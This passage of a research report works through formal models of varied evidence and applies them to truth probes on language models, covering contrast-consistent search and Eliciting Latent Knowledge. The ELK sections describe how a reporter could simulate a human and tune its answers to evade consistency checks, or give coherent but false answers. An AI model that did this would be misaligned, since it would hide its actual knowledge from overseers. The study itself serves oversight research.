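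Their model keeps Claveau's stuck sources and adds two quantities, p and q. The consequence holds with probability p if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability q if it is false. The probability that a source is stuck on yes is u = α(1 − ρ). The table gives the likelihood ratio for two positive reports in each of four structures. (Claveau and Grenier print the inverse.) The last two columns give the posterior probability of the hypothesis when its prior is 0.5, ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, which makes u = 0.15. One column is for a common consequence, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, and the other is for a rare one, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.05.

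| Structure | Likelihood ratio | Common consequence | Rare consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same source, same consequence | (pρ + u) / (qρ + u) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| B: two sources, same consequence | (pρ² + 2pρu + u²) / (qρ² + 2qρu + u²) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C: same source, two consequences | (p²ρ + u) / (q²ρ + u) | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| D: two sources, two consequences | ((pρ + u) / (qρ + u))² | 0.88 | 0.79 |

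Each term in the formulas is the probability of one way to get two positive reports. In A, either the source is reliable and the consequence holds (pρ), or the source is stuck on yes (u). In B, both sources may be reliable (pρ²), one may be reliable while the other is stuck on yes (2pρu), or both may be stuck (u²). In C, a reliable source gives two positive reports only if both consequences hold, which has probability p² if the hypothesis is true. The model assumes that, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning that one consequence holds doesn't make the other more likely.

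For the common consequence, the thesis holds throughout. Adding a second source and adding a second consequence raise the probability of the hypothesis by almost the same amount, and adding both raises it most. For the rare consequence, a second source still raises the probability, but a second consequence lowers it, from 0.66 to 0.58 between A and C and from 0.80 to 0.79 between B and D.

D beats A for all values, because its ratio is the square of A's. A second independent source also always helps, whether the reports are about one consequence (B beats A) or two (D beats C). To see why B beats A, suppose the consequence holds and both reports are positive. With one source, the odds that it is reliable rather than stuck on yes are ρ to u, or about 4.7 to 1 in the example. With two sources, the odds that at least one is reliable are ρ² + 2ρu to u², or about 31 to 1.

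The comparison between A and C has no such guarantee. A beats C when its likelihood ratio is larger, which means:

(pρ + u)(q²ρ + u) > (qρ + u)(p²ρ + u)

Multiplying out, cancelling u² and collecting terms gives:

ρu(p − q) − ρu(p² − q²) > ρ²pq(p − q)

Since p is greater than q, we can divide both sides by ρ(p − q). Writing u out in full, the condition is:

α(1 − ρ)(1 − p − q) > ρpq

For the rare consequence, the left side is 0.0975 and the right side is 0.0105, so A wins easily. For the common consequence, p + q is more than 1, so the left side is negative and A cannot win. The same steps show that B beats D when u²(1 − p − q) > (ρ² + 2ρu)pq. For the rare consequence, these two sides are 0.0146 and 0.0105, which is why the difference between B and D is so small there.

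The reversal happens because a second positive report, if it is about a new consequence, counts heavily against the source's reliability. A source stuck on yes would certainly give two positive reports, while a reliable one would do so only 9% of the time even if the hypothesis is true, because both consequences are rare. The probability that the source is stuck on yes starts at 15% and rises to 55% after the first report. A second report raises it to 82% if it is about a new consequence, but leaves it at 55% if it is about the old one. If the source is reliable, the report about a new consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 86% to 97%, but that gain is small next to the loss of trust in the source.

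The second report can even lower the probability of the hypothesis. In A it changes nothing, so A's 0.66 is also the probability after a single report. In C, the second positive report lowers the probability from 0.66 to 0.58.

### How often the reversals occur

Claveau had suggested in 2013 that the thesis might fail only for sources so poor that nobody would call their reports evidence. Claveau and Grenier give a counterexample. A source has a 75% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, a 33% chance of always giving positive reports. It reports on a consequence of the hypothesis that holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, so the report is clearly evidence. Yet a second positive report from the same source, about another such consequence, lowers the probability to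 67%.

The reversal can occur at any level of reliability short of certainty. If q is zero, one correct positive report proves the hypothesis, and a correct report about a second consequence adds nothing. But the second report still makes it more likely that the source is stuck, unless the consequence was certain to hold. So if p is less than 1, A beats C and B beats D once q is small enough, whatever the values of ρ and α. The reversal is therefore most likely with telltale signs, which almost never appear when the hypothesis is false but often fail to appear when it is true.

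The reversal requires p + q to be less than 1, so the consequence must be more likely to be absent when the hypothesis is true than present when it is false. Such consequences are common. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which more tests had this pattern than the opposite one. Across all combinations of the four quantities with p greater than q, A beats C in 28% and B beats D in 18%. These shares are not the probabilities of a reversal in practice, because nobody knows how often each combination occurs in real cases.

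### Partial independence

The structures so far treat two sources as either independent or effectively one. Real sources often fall in between. Two research teams, for example, may use different equipment but share a flawed assumption. Claveau modelled this with a number δ that runs from 0 for a single source to 1 for independent ones. He set the probability that both sources are reliable to ρ^(1+δ), which gives ρ for a single source and ρ² for independent ones, and treated the probabilities of two matching biases in the same way.

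He found that a small step towards independence can weaken the evidence, but only if each source is less than 18% likely to be reliable. Claveau and Grenier extended the scheme to different consequences, and found that a step towards independent sources can then weaken the evidence at any level of reliability. When they also let the consequences be partly independent, a slight increase in the variety of consequences failed to strengthen the evidence in about 28% of combinations.

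These results depend heavily on how δ works. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, showed that Claveau's formulas sometimes produce negative probabilities. For example, if each source is 12.5% likely to be reliable and an unreliable one is 97.5% likely to be stuck on yes, then a tenth of the way towards independence, the probability that the first source is stuck on yes and the second on no is −0.15%. Landes also tried a similar scheme on Bovens and Hartmann's randomisers, but there changing δ also changes the reliability of each source, for example from 20% to just under 19% halfway along, so δ no longer varies independence alone.

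Landes proposes a simpler measure, which moves each probability linearly from its value for a single source to its value for two independent sources. This is equivalent to a lottery in which the sources are independent with probability λ and are otherwise the same source. The probability of two positive reports is then linear in λ, whether the hypothesis is true or false. The ratio of two such functions can only rise throughout or fall throughout, so partial independence helps exactly when full independence does. Claveau's counterexamples do not arise on this measure.

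Landes acknowledges that some of Claveau's reversals involve only valid probabilities, so negative probabilities can't explain them all. One such reversal occurs when each source is 5% likely to be reliable, an unreliable source is 80% likely to be stuck on yes, and the sources are a fifth of the way towards independence. Two positive reports then give the hypothesis a probability of 51.3%, compared with 51.6% for a single source. But Claveau's formulas here pair a reliable first source with a second source stuck on no 1.8% of the time and with one stuck on yes only 0.5% of the time, even though sources stuck on yes are four times as common. The reversal comes from this strange pairing, so Landes seems right to blame the measure. Landes's criticism doesn't apply to the reversals between A and C and between B and D, because they don't involve partial independence.

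### Reliable sources that make mistakes

All the models above assume that a reliable source is never wrong and that an unreliable one carries no information. Osimani and Landes relax both assumptions. In their model, a reliable source gives a positive report with probability t if the hypothesis is true and f if it is false. A biased source is more likely to give a positive report in both cases, with probabilities T and F, but it doesn't always give one. Their example, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, is a drug study whose sponsor wants a favourable result.

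If the hypothesis is true, one source gives two positive reports with probability ρt² + (1 − ρ)T², and two independent sources do so with probability (ρt + (1 − ρ)T)². The first is larger by a factor that, for a given ρ, depends only on the ratio T/t and grows with it. If the hypothesis is false, the factor depends in the same way on F/f. Repetition therefore beats independence when T/t is greater than F/f, or equivalently:

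T/F > t/f

These are the likelihood ratios of a positive report from each kind of source. The thesis fails exactly when a positive report from a biased source is stronger evidence than one from a reliable source, regardless of how likely the source is to be biased. The explanation is almost the reverse of Bovens and Hartmann's. Two positive reports from one source make it more likely that the source is biased. This normally weakens the evidence, and strengthens it only in the unusual case where biased reports are stronger evidence than reliable ones.

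For a typical medical study, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, t/f is 16. Even if a biased study always detected a real effect (T = 100%), its false positive rate F would have to be below 6.25% for the thesis to fail. (Osimani and Landes give 21% in their worked example, but they have swapped the two error rates.) The model also requires F to be above 5%, so less than 1% of the possible combinations of T and F qualify. When the thesis does fail, the difference is small. If T is 100%, F is 6% and half of all studies are biased, repeating a study gives a likelihood ratio of 269, and running an independent one gives 268.

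Osimani and Landes describe the region where the thesis fails as considerably smaller than in the earlier models. They are right for studies like this one, but if all four rates can take any value that fits the model, with t greater than f, the thesis fails in one sixth of cases, about the same share as for Bovens and Hartmann's randomisers. Osimani and Landes have a better argument, which is that real bias tends to be severe. A heavily biased study produces many false positives, which puts it far outside the region where the thesis fails.

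### What survives

Claveau and Grenier keep the thesis as a rule of thumb with exceptions, but the case for independent sources is stronger than that. Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions require a source that answers at random yet might answer differently when asked again, and Osimani and Landes's require a biased source whose reports are better evidence than a reliable one's. Outside such cases, a second independent source helps. Testing more consequences is less dependable. With two reports, it is sure to help when p + q is at least 1, but it can weaken confirmation when the consequences are rarer. In longer runs from a single source, it can weaken confirmation even when the consequences are common.

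The table below extends the four structures to more than two positive reports, which makes the limits of each strategy clearer. It uses the common consequence and the same values as before. Every report in D comes from a new source and is about a new consequence.

| Positive reports | A: nothing varies | B: sources vary | C: consequences vary | D: both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
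| 2 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.61 | more than 0.99 |

B levels off at 0.82 because any number of sources can establish only that the consequence holds, which has a likelihood ratio of p/q, or 4.5. D has no such ceiling, so it must eventually overtake B even where B starts ahead. With the rare consequence, D is already ahead after three reports, at 0.88 to B's 0.85.

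C improves at first and then gets worse. Even if the hypothesis is true, each consequence has a 10% chance of being false, so all twenty would hold only 12% of the time. A reliable source would report any failure. After twenty positive reports, there is therefore a 78% chance that the source always reports yes, whatever the truth, and the hypothesis is less probable than it was after one report.

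## What cross-domain agreement can show about a single model

A long run of agreement is weakest as evidence when a single source reports on many consequences of a hypothesis, as one probe reading one language model does. The philosophers who modelled varied evidence had witnesses, instruments and medical studies in mind. This report extends their work to probes, and the extension is only as good as the resemblance between a probe and those sources.

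Suppose nobody could measure altitude, and researchers wanted to know whether La Paz is higher than Lima. They could probe a model on claims from other subjects that are more likely to be true if La Paz is higher. For example, water would boil at a lower temperature in La Paz (physics), pasta would take longer to cook there (cooking), and visitors from Lima would get short of breath (medicine). The parts of the confirmation models correspond to parts of this example as follows.

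| Confirmation model | Probe |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A claim nobody can check directly |
| Testable consequence | A linked claim from another subject |
| Source | The model and the probe together |
| Positive report | A reading of "true" |
| Unreliable source | A probe that reads something other than the model's beliefs, or a model whose beliefs are wrong |

The last row combines two failures that need different remedies. A better probe will help with wrong readings only if the model's beliefs are right.

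### Different subjects, same source

The three readings cover different subjects but share almost everything else. All the activations came from one set of weights, trained once on one body of text. One probe converted the activations into readings, and the researchers presumably put all the statements in the same format. Any of these shared parts could make all three readings wrong at once. If the training text repeats a mistake about La Paz, the model may have derived all three claims from it. If the probe tracks what most people believe, it does so in cooking as well as in physics. This is Claveau and Grenier's structure C, in which one source has several consequences.

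Some errors affect only one subject. For example, a model may have learned physics from textbooks and cooking from blogs, and a mistake in the blogs need not appear in the textbooks. Agreement across subjects is reasonable evidence against such errors. It is much weaker evidence against a fault in the probe, because researchers use the same probe in every subject.

More independent evidence would have to come from a different source, such as a second model trained on different text or a thermometer reading of boiling water in La Paz. A second model trained on mostly the same web pages would help less, because it would probably have learned many of the same mistakes.

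### Random and systematic errors

How strongly agreement supports a source's reliability depends on how the source goes wrong. In the earlier example, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, the source has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has a 0.2 chance of saying yes. Suppose for simplicity that each consequence holds exactly when the hypothesis does. If an unreliable source's errors are random, a second yes raises the probability that the source is reliable from 0.38 to 0.76, and ten yeses raise it above 0.99. If an unreliable source has a fixed bias, so that it gives the same answer every time, the probability stays at 0.38 however many yeses follow the first.

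The difference remains when the consequences are less tightly linked to the hypothesis. Suppose each consequence holds 90% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If errors are random, two yeses raise the probability that the source is reliable to 0.72. If errors come from a fixed bias, the second yes lowers that probability from 0.38 to 0.34, because a reliable source would sometimes have found that a consequence failed.

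Running the same statement through the same model again gives the same activation and the same probe reading, so repetition adds no evidence. The value of agreement across different statements depends on what the probe has learned to detect. A probe that has fitted noise in its training examples will give unrelated readings for linked statements, like a source that answers at random. Several yeses in a row on linked statements would therefore be good evidence that the probe has not just fitted noise.

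A probe that detects a rival feature, meaning some property other than truth, is closer to a source with a fixed bias. Its answers depend on that property rather than always being "yes", which would be easy to catch by adding statements that should read as false. Suppose the probe detects the opinions of a writer whom the model is imitating, and there is a 0.2 chance that this writer thinks La Paz is higher than Lima. If the writer's opinions are consistent and well informed about boiling and breathing, a writer who accepts the altitude claim will accept its consequences too. After the probe's first "yes" output, the others follow, exactly as with a fixed bias. If the writer's opinions are a jumble, each further "yes" is a surprise, as it would be from a source that answers at random.

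Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, describes witnesses with a fixed bias. A detective knows that either everyone in a room saw a murder or nobody did, and that they have all committed to giving the same answer. The detective learns something when the first person names a suspect, but learns nothing more by asking the others.

### Variety as the elimination of rivals

A better argument for cross-domain checks does not need independent sources. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. To find out whether the motion was peculiar to that pollen, he tried other plants and then powdered minerals, which also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin concluded that the motion came from within the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

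Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, points out that these experiments were not independent in the usual senses. Two that used the same water and the same method of suspending particles could mislead for the same reason. The experiments were persuasive because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. For instance, a vital force in living matter is hard to accept as the explanation when minerals move too.

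The philosopher Paul Horwich had proposed an account of this kind in 1982. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, sets out his argument. Let H₁ be the favoured hypothesis and H₂, H₃ and so on its rivals. If H₁ implies both a varied and a narrow body of evidence, then:

P(H₁ | varied) / P(H₁ | narrow) = P(narrow) / P(varied)

The probability of each body of evidence is the sum of P(Hᵢ) × P(evidence | Hᵢ) over all the hypotheses. Varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than repetitive evidence does when the plausible rivals make the varied evidence improbable. Suppose molecular motion has a prior probability of 20%, and two rivals, a force peculiar to pollen and a force in all living matter, have 40% each. Motion in three kinds of pollen is certain on all three hypotheses, so observing it leaves molecular motion at 20%. If motion in pollen, wood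 and stone is certain on molecular motion but has only a 5% probability on either rival, the same number of experiments raises molecular motion to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%.

Horwich's proof requires a complete list of hypotheses, only one of which can be true, and a favoured hypothesis that implies the evidence. Schupbach's version allows for explanations nobody has thought of, and requires only that the favoured hypothesis strongly explain the new result while the rival strongly explains its absence. If the two cannot both be true, how much the favoured hypothesis gains in probability depends on how probable the rival was. Excluding a rival that had a probability of 50% at least doubles the probability of the favoured hypothesis, while excluding one that had 10% may raise it by only a ninth. Schupbach's version also covers rivals that could be true together, which matters because a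 probe might respond to a mixture of truth and popularity.

Probing has produced a case like Brown's minerals. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained in 2023 on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had given the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes were therefore not detecting a general representation of truth. A check can expose a bad probe without a second source if it varies something the rival explanation depends on.

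School subjects are a poor guide to which evidence is diverse. A linked pair of claims from physics and cooking does nothing to rule out popular opinion as what a probe detects if most people are right about both claims. A better pair would have a premise that most people know and a consequence that most people get wrong. The philosopher Branden Fitelson objected that Horwich had described what diverse evidence achieves without saying what makes it diverse. This is not a serious drawback for probes, since a researcher can start from a specific rival explanation and ask where it would fail.

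Harris argues that Schupbach's eliminative account does not extend easily from experiments to scientific models. If several epidemic models predict that a treatment will end an outbreak, the fact that the treatment works cannot by itself explain why they predict it. The explanation must also include the fact that the models are adequate, and not by luck. Probe readings raise the same difficulty. The altitude of La Paz explains a reading only if the language model has learned about it and the probe detects what the model has learned. It is therefore cleaner to apply Schupbach's account first to a hypothesis about the probe.

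### Three candidates for what a probe reads

Suppose the probe may be reading truth, in the sense of the model's own internal beliefs, popular opinion, or a coherent simulated viewpoint, such as the opinions of one well-informed but mistaken author. For illustration, suppose their prior probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Researchers test the probe on linked pairs of statements from different subjects, and a pair passes if the two readings fit together. The pass rates, also illustrative, are 0.95 for both truth and the simulated viewpoint, and 0.7 for popular opinion.

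Popular opinion gets the lower rate because majorities can be inconsistent even when no individual is. A single author's viewpoint does not have this problem. For example, of three people considering the La Paz claims from the first section, one might accept the geography, the physics and the cooking, another only the geography, and the third only the physics. Each person is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise (the geography and the physics) and a majority rejects the conclusion about cooking.

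If the checks are independent given what the probe reads, each candidate's weight after n passes is its prior times its pass rate to the power n. After ten passes, the weights are 0.4 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.239 for truth, 0.4 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.011 for popular opinion and 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.120 for the simulated viewpoint. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities below.

| Passes in a row | Truth | Popular opinion | Simulated viewpoint |
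|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.67 | less than 0.01 | 0.33 |

Ten passes nearly eliminate popular opinion without requiring any labels, but they also make the simulated viewpoint more probable. Truth was twice as probable as the simulated viewpoint before the test, and it remains twice as probable after any number of passes, so its probability can never exceed two thirds. Failures don't change this ratio either, because both candidates fail 5% of the time. After nine passes and one failure, the probabilities are 0.53 for truth, 0.27 for the simulated viewpoint and 0.20 for popular opinion.

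The calculation also shows how varied subject matter helps. If the ten pairs were close variants of one another, popular opinion might pass all of them or none. In the extreme case, ten passes would provide no more evidence than one, and popular opinion would still have a probability of 0.33. Pairs from unrelated subjects are less likely to pass or fail together, so they rule out an incoherent rival faster, but they do not distinguish truth from an equally coherent rival.

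Questions with known answers could help distinguish the model's own view from a simulated viewpoint or popular opinion. Suppose the simulated viewpoint and popular opinion are each right on half of a set of hard questions, while the model's own view is right on 95%. Five correct answers after the ten passes would raise the probability of truth from 0.65 to 0.98. This works only if the rival's answers differ from the model's own view on questions people can check, and the most troublesome rivals may give the same answers on those questions.

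### Coherent rivals

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe such a rival in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Researchers train the reporter on simple situations where people know the answer.

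Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own knowledge into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there. More questions with known answers would not distinguish the two, because people can supply answers only where they can tell what happened. A probe is a simple kind of reporter, so it could also be a human simulator.

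Christiano and colleagues consider consistency checks as a remedy. People could compare the reporter's answers for two nearly identical break-ins, in only one of which the tampering is visible. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably simulating a human. A subtler check looks for odd patterns across many cases, which can expose a human simulator even when each of its answers is plausible. Suppose the system often takes an innocuous-looking step that people don't know has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera and only a 1% chance of saving the diamond. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. A person who considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely will split these cases between the two, giving each about 25%. The person will almost never infer both, although two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the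 time, so the two inferences are negatively correlated. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, without this correlation.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" warns that training a reporter, the component that answers questions about what a model knows, to pass consistency checks might produce a better cheat. The reporter could start with the human's beliefs, find the correlations that would give it away, and adjust its answers to remove them. The report argues that some strategy of this kind probably always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. It calls this argument "very far from watertight", and some check might make cheating harder than answering honestly. The report also looks for any conceivable failure, so it does not estimate how likely this one is. A linear probe that researchers test only after training cannot have adjusted to the test.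 The danger is greater if they train or select probes to pass it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could give answers that are perfectly consistent but mostly false. To discourage human simulators, one might reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. But a reporter could use that state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits what the camera shows, then answer every question as if that world were the real one.

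Herrmann and Levinstein list properties that a probe might track instead of truth: being true at some other possible world, being believed by most Westerners, or being both true and easily verified. Because of such alternatives, they think coherence alone cannot identify belief. Their argument is strongest for the first. Every statement is either true or false at a possible world, and every law of logic holds there, so no logical check could rule that alternative out.

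The other two properties, being believed by most Westerners and being easy to verify, are coherent only for familiar claims. In their example, one statement is that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and the other is that it is odd. Most Westerners believe neither statement, and neither is easy to verify. A probe for either property should therefore give a negative result for both, which fails a check that requires exactly one positive. The same probe could pass that check on whether Paris is in France. Consistency checks on claims that nobody can settle may therefore rule out alternatives to truth that accuracy tests on settled claims would miss. The human simulator would pass even this check, because a sensible person gives each answer a probability of one half.

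### How many coherent rivals could a model contain?

The best reply to this argument is that most coherent rivals are only logical possibilities. A probe can detect a feature only if the model's activations carry it, and training favours features that help to predict text. A complete description of a world in which Lima is higher than La Paz, and everything else has changed to match, would not help with prediction. Computing whether one particular celebrity would agree with each sentence usually would not help either. If a model represents only a few coherent features that resemble truth, passing the checks narrows the search to those few.

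In the three-candidate example, this reply amounts to a lower prior for the simulated viewpoint. Lowering that prior from 0.2 to 0.02, and adding the difference to the prior for popular opinion, raises the ceiling on the probability of truth from 0.67 to 0.95. The lower prior has to come from evidence about what models represent, because the consistency checks cannot supply it.

Representing an arbitrary world would do little to help a language model predict text, which is a good reason to doubt that its internal beliefs describe one. This argument is weak against human viewpoints, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and an author's beliefs are often a better guide to the next sentence than the truth is. For example, a model that continues an astrology column needs to track what astrologers think. Later experiments found probes that picked up a simulated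 character's opinion.

A preference for simplicity does not reliably select the direct translator either. Christiano and colleagues note that a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator only needs to match the predictor's concepts with human ones. That seems to make the translator simpler, but if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, the matching could become more complicated than the simulation. Christiano and colleagues also point out that a predictor may already contain a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. A language model trained on human writing very probably contains one. A probe could then read off a human viewpoint that the model had already computed, without simulating anyone.

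Their preferred approach is to ask why a reporter is consistent. The direct translator's answers would fit together because the predictor contains connections between the corresponding facts, while the human simulator's would fit together because it searches for a consistent explanation of what the camera shows. They admit they cannot yet say precisely what counts as a reason for consistency.

A short list of coherent rivals would also let researchers identify some of a model's beliefs without knowing which candidate is the model's own view. Another of Harris's detective stories illustrates this. Exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder, and the detective does not know who. If everyone names the same suspect without colluding, the witness must have named that suspect too. Similarly, if researchers could find every coherent truth-like feature in a model, and knew that one of them was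 the model's own view, they could conclude that the model believes any claim on which all the features agree. The method would give no answer where the features disagree, as they would if the model knew of a theft that a human observer had missed.

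## Probes trained on consistency alone

Researchers use consistency to train probes as well as to test them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method for doing this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS needs no statements labelled true or false. A statement and its negation always have opposite truth values, and the researchers reasoned that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to have this structure. A probe that finds a feature with this structure may therefore have found what the model takes to be true, even on questions nobody can answer.

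### How contrast-consistent search works

The method starts from yes-or-no questions and turns each one into a contrast pair, which is the same question completed with two opposite answers:

- "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- "Are cats mammals? No"

One of the two texts is true, but the method does not use information about which one. Other pairs of opposites also work, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for the sentiment of a film review. The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.

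The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, then do the same for the "No" activations. After this step, called normalisation, both groups have the same average. The remaining difference within a pair should mostly reflect which answer is true.

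The probe is linear, like the one described in the first section. Call its reading for the "Yes" text p⁺ and its reading for the "No" text p⁻. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

Consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

Confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Neither penalty is enough alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has no consistency loss, and a probe that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss, but both are useless. The table gives the losses of five probes on the question about cats.

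| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and fairly sure | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Wrong and fairly sure | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |

No constant output does better than 0.4, so training strongly pushes the probe away from constants. Because the result depends on the random starting weights, Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the version with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answered "yes" if the result was above 0.5. For the first probe in the table, the average is 0.925, so the answer is "yes".

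These readings are not the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a probe with readings of 0.6 and 0.4 can reduce its loss from 0.16 to 0.0001 by moving them to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. At best, then, the method shows which answer a model favours, which is a drawback for questions that have no definite answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mixed maths problems with contested political claims and looked for methods that were confident only about the maths. None of the methods they tested, including CCS, managed this reliably.

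### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with direct questioning, which takes the answer the model gives the higher probability. They also tried a calibrated version, which shifts the cut-off so that half of the answers come out each way. As a ceiling, they trained a probe on the same activations with the correct labels.

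| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 62.8% |
| Direct questioning, calibrated | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

The averages leave out one model, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Guessing would score 50%, so CCS gained about 21 points over guessing, compared with 34 for the labelled probe. The benefit varied a lot between models. Compared with calibrated questioning, CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa. For GPT-J, the only one of the six built like today's chat models, CCS reached just 61.7%. Because training selected the probes for consistency, only their accuracy is evidence for the method.

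The researchers also tried to mislead the models by placing absurd answers before the real question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were barely affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% under direct questioning, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The falsehoods may not have caused the drop, because a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. CCS also held up only in the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. In the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as direct questioning did. The test therefore shows that useful information can survive in one part of a model when the model's answers get worse. Burns and colleagues did not test deception, which they left to future work.

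Another experiment gives clearer evidence that CCS can find information missing from a model's outputs. The researchers placed the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before an Amazon review, and used a model trained only to fill in hidden words. The output probabilities at the end of this text should contain little information about the review's sentiment. Answers based on them were 71.6% accurate, compared with 93.7% for CCS.

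The probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had only learned that "Yes" was usually the right answer in one dataset could not have done this. However, Burns and colleagues helped the transfer somewhat by normalising each new dataset with its own averages.

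### Where labels still come in

The first and last probes in the table of losses give opposite answers and have the same loss. Reversing all of an accurate probe's answers leaves it just as consistent and confident. Training therefore sorts the statements into two groups with opposite truth values without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues used labels to decide, scoring both possibilities on each test set and keeping the higher accuracy. Their reported accuracies could therefore never fall below 50%, even if a probe's answers were reversed on a new task. Canavan and colleagues still used labels to choose the direction in 2026.

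A probe trained on consistency alone can sort statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues suggest using sentences joined by "and" to find out. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "snow is black" in different groups. Exactly one of them is true, so "cats are mammals and snow is black" must be false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one. Negation can't show which group is false, because a statement and its negation still have opposite values if we swap "true" and "false" everywhere. The same swap makes "and" behave like "or", so the combined sentences would no longer follow the rule for "and". The proposal requires the model to evaluate combined sentences and the probe to work on them, and Burns and colleagues describe it only as possible in principle.

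If some answers are known, they can usually identify which of the probe's two groups is the true one. For a probe that is right 70% of the time and makes independent errors, a majority vote over eleven known facts identifies the true group about 92% of the time. This works for questions with unknown answers only if the probe's direction doesn't reverse between the known facts and those questions.

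The original experiments also used labels in choosing the data. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that all the training sets contained equal numbers of each correct answer, and shows that CCS can fail without this balance. Someone who doesn't know the answers usually can't tell how balanced they are. Normalisation helps explain why imbalance matters. Suppose truth adds 1 to an activation along some direction and falsehood subtracts 1, and that the correct answer is "yes" for 90% of the questions. The "Yes" texts then average 0.8 along that direction and the "No" texts average −0.8. After normalisation, the two texts for a question whose answer is "yes" are at 0.2 and −0.2 instead of 1 and −1, so CCS can more easily pick up another feature instead. For the few questions whose answer is "no", the texts are at −1.8 and 1.8. If every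 answer is "yes", normalisation removes the truth signal completely.

### Two theorems about the loss

Swapping all the answers is one of many changes that leave the loss the same. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about how little the loss determines.

The first theorem states that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Take the feature of having an even number of letters. We can define a probe that outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The proof has three steps:

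1. The two readings always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is 0.
2. One of the readings is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0.
3. The averaged prediction is 1 if the number of letters is even and 0 if it is odd, so the probe answers by counting letters.

This probe answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" because the question has 14 letters, and "no" to "Is snow white?" because it has 11, with a loss of zero on both.

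A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches them. The second theorem covers real probes as well. It states that any probe can be turned into one that gives any answers we like, with the same loss. The proof needs a small correction to the confidence loss, which in its original form rewards readings near 0 but not readings near 1. The corrected version is:

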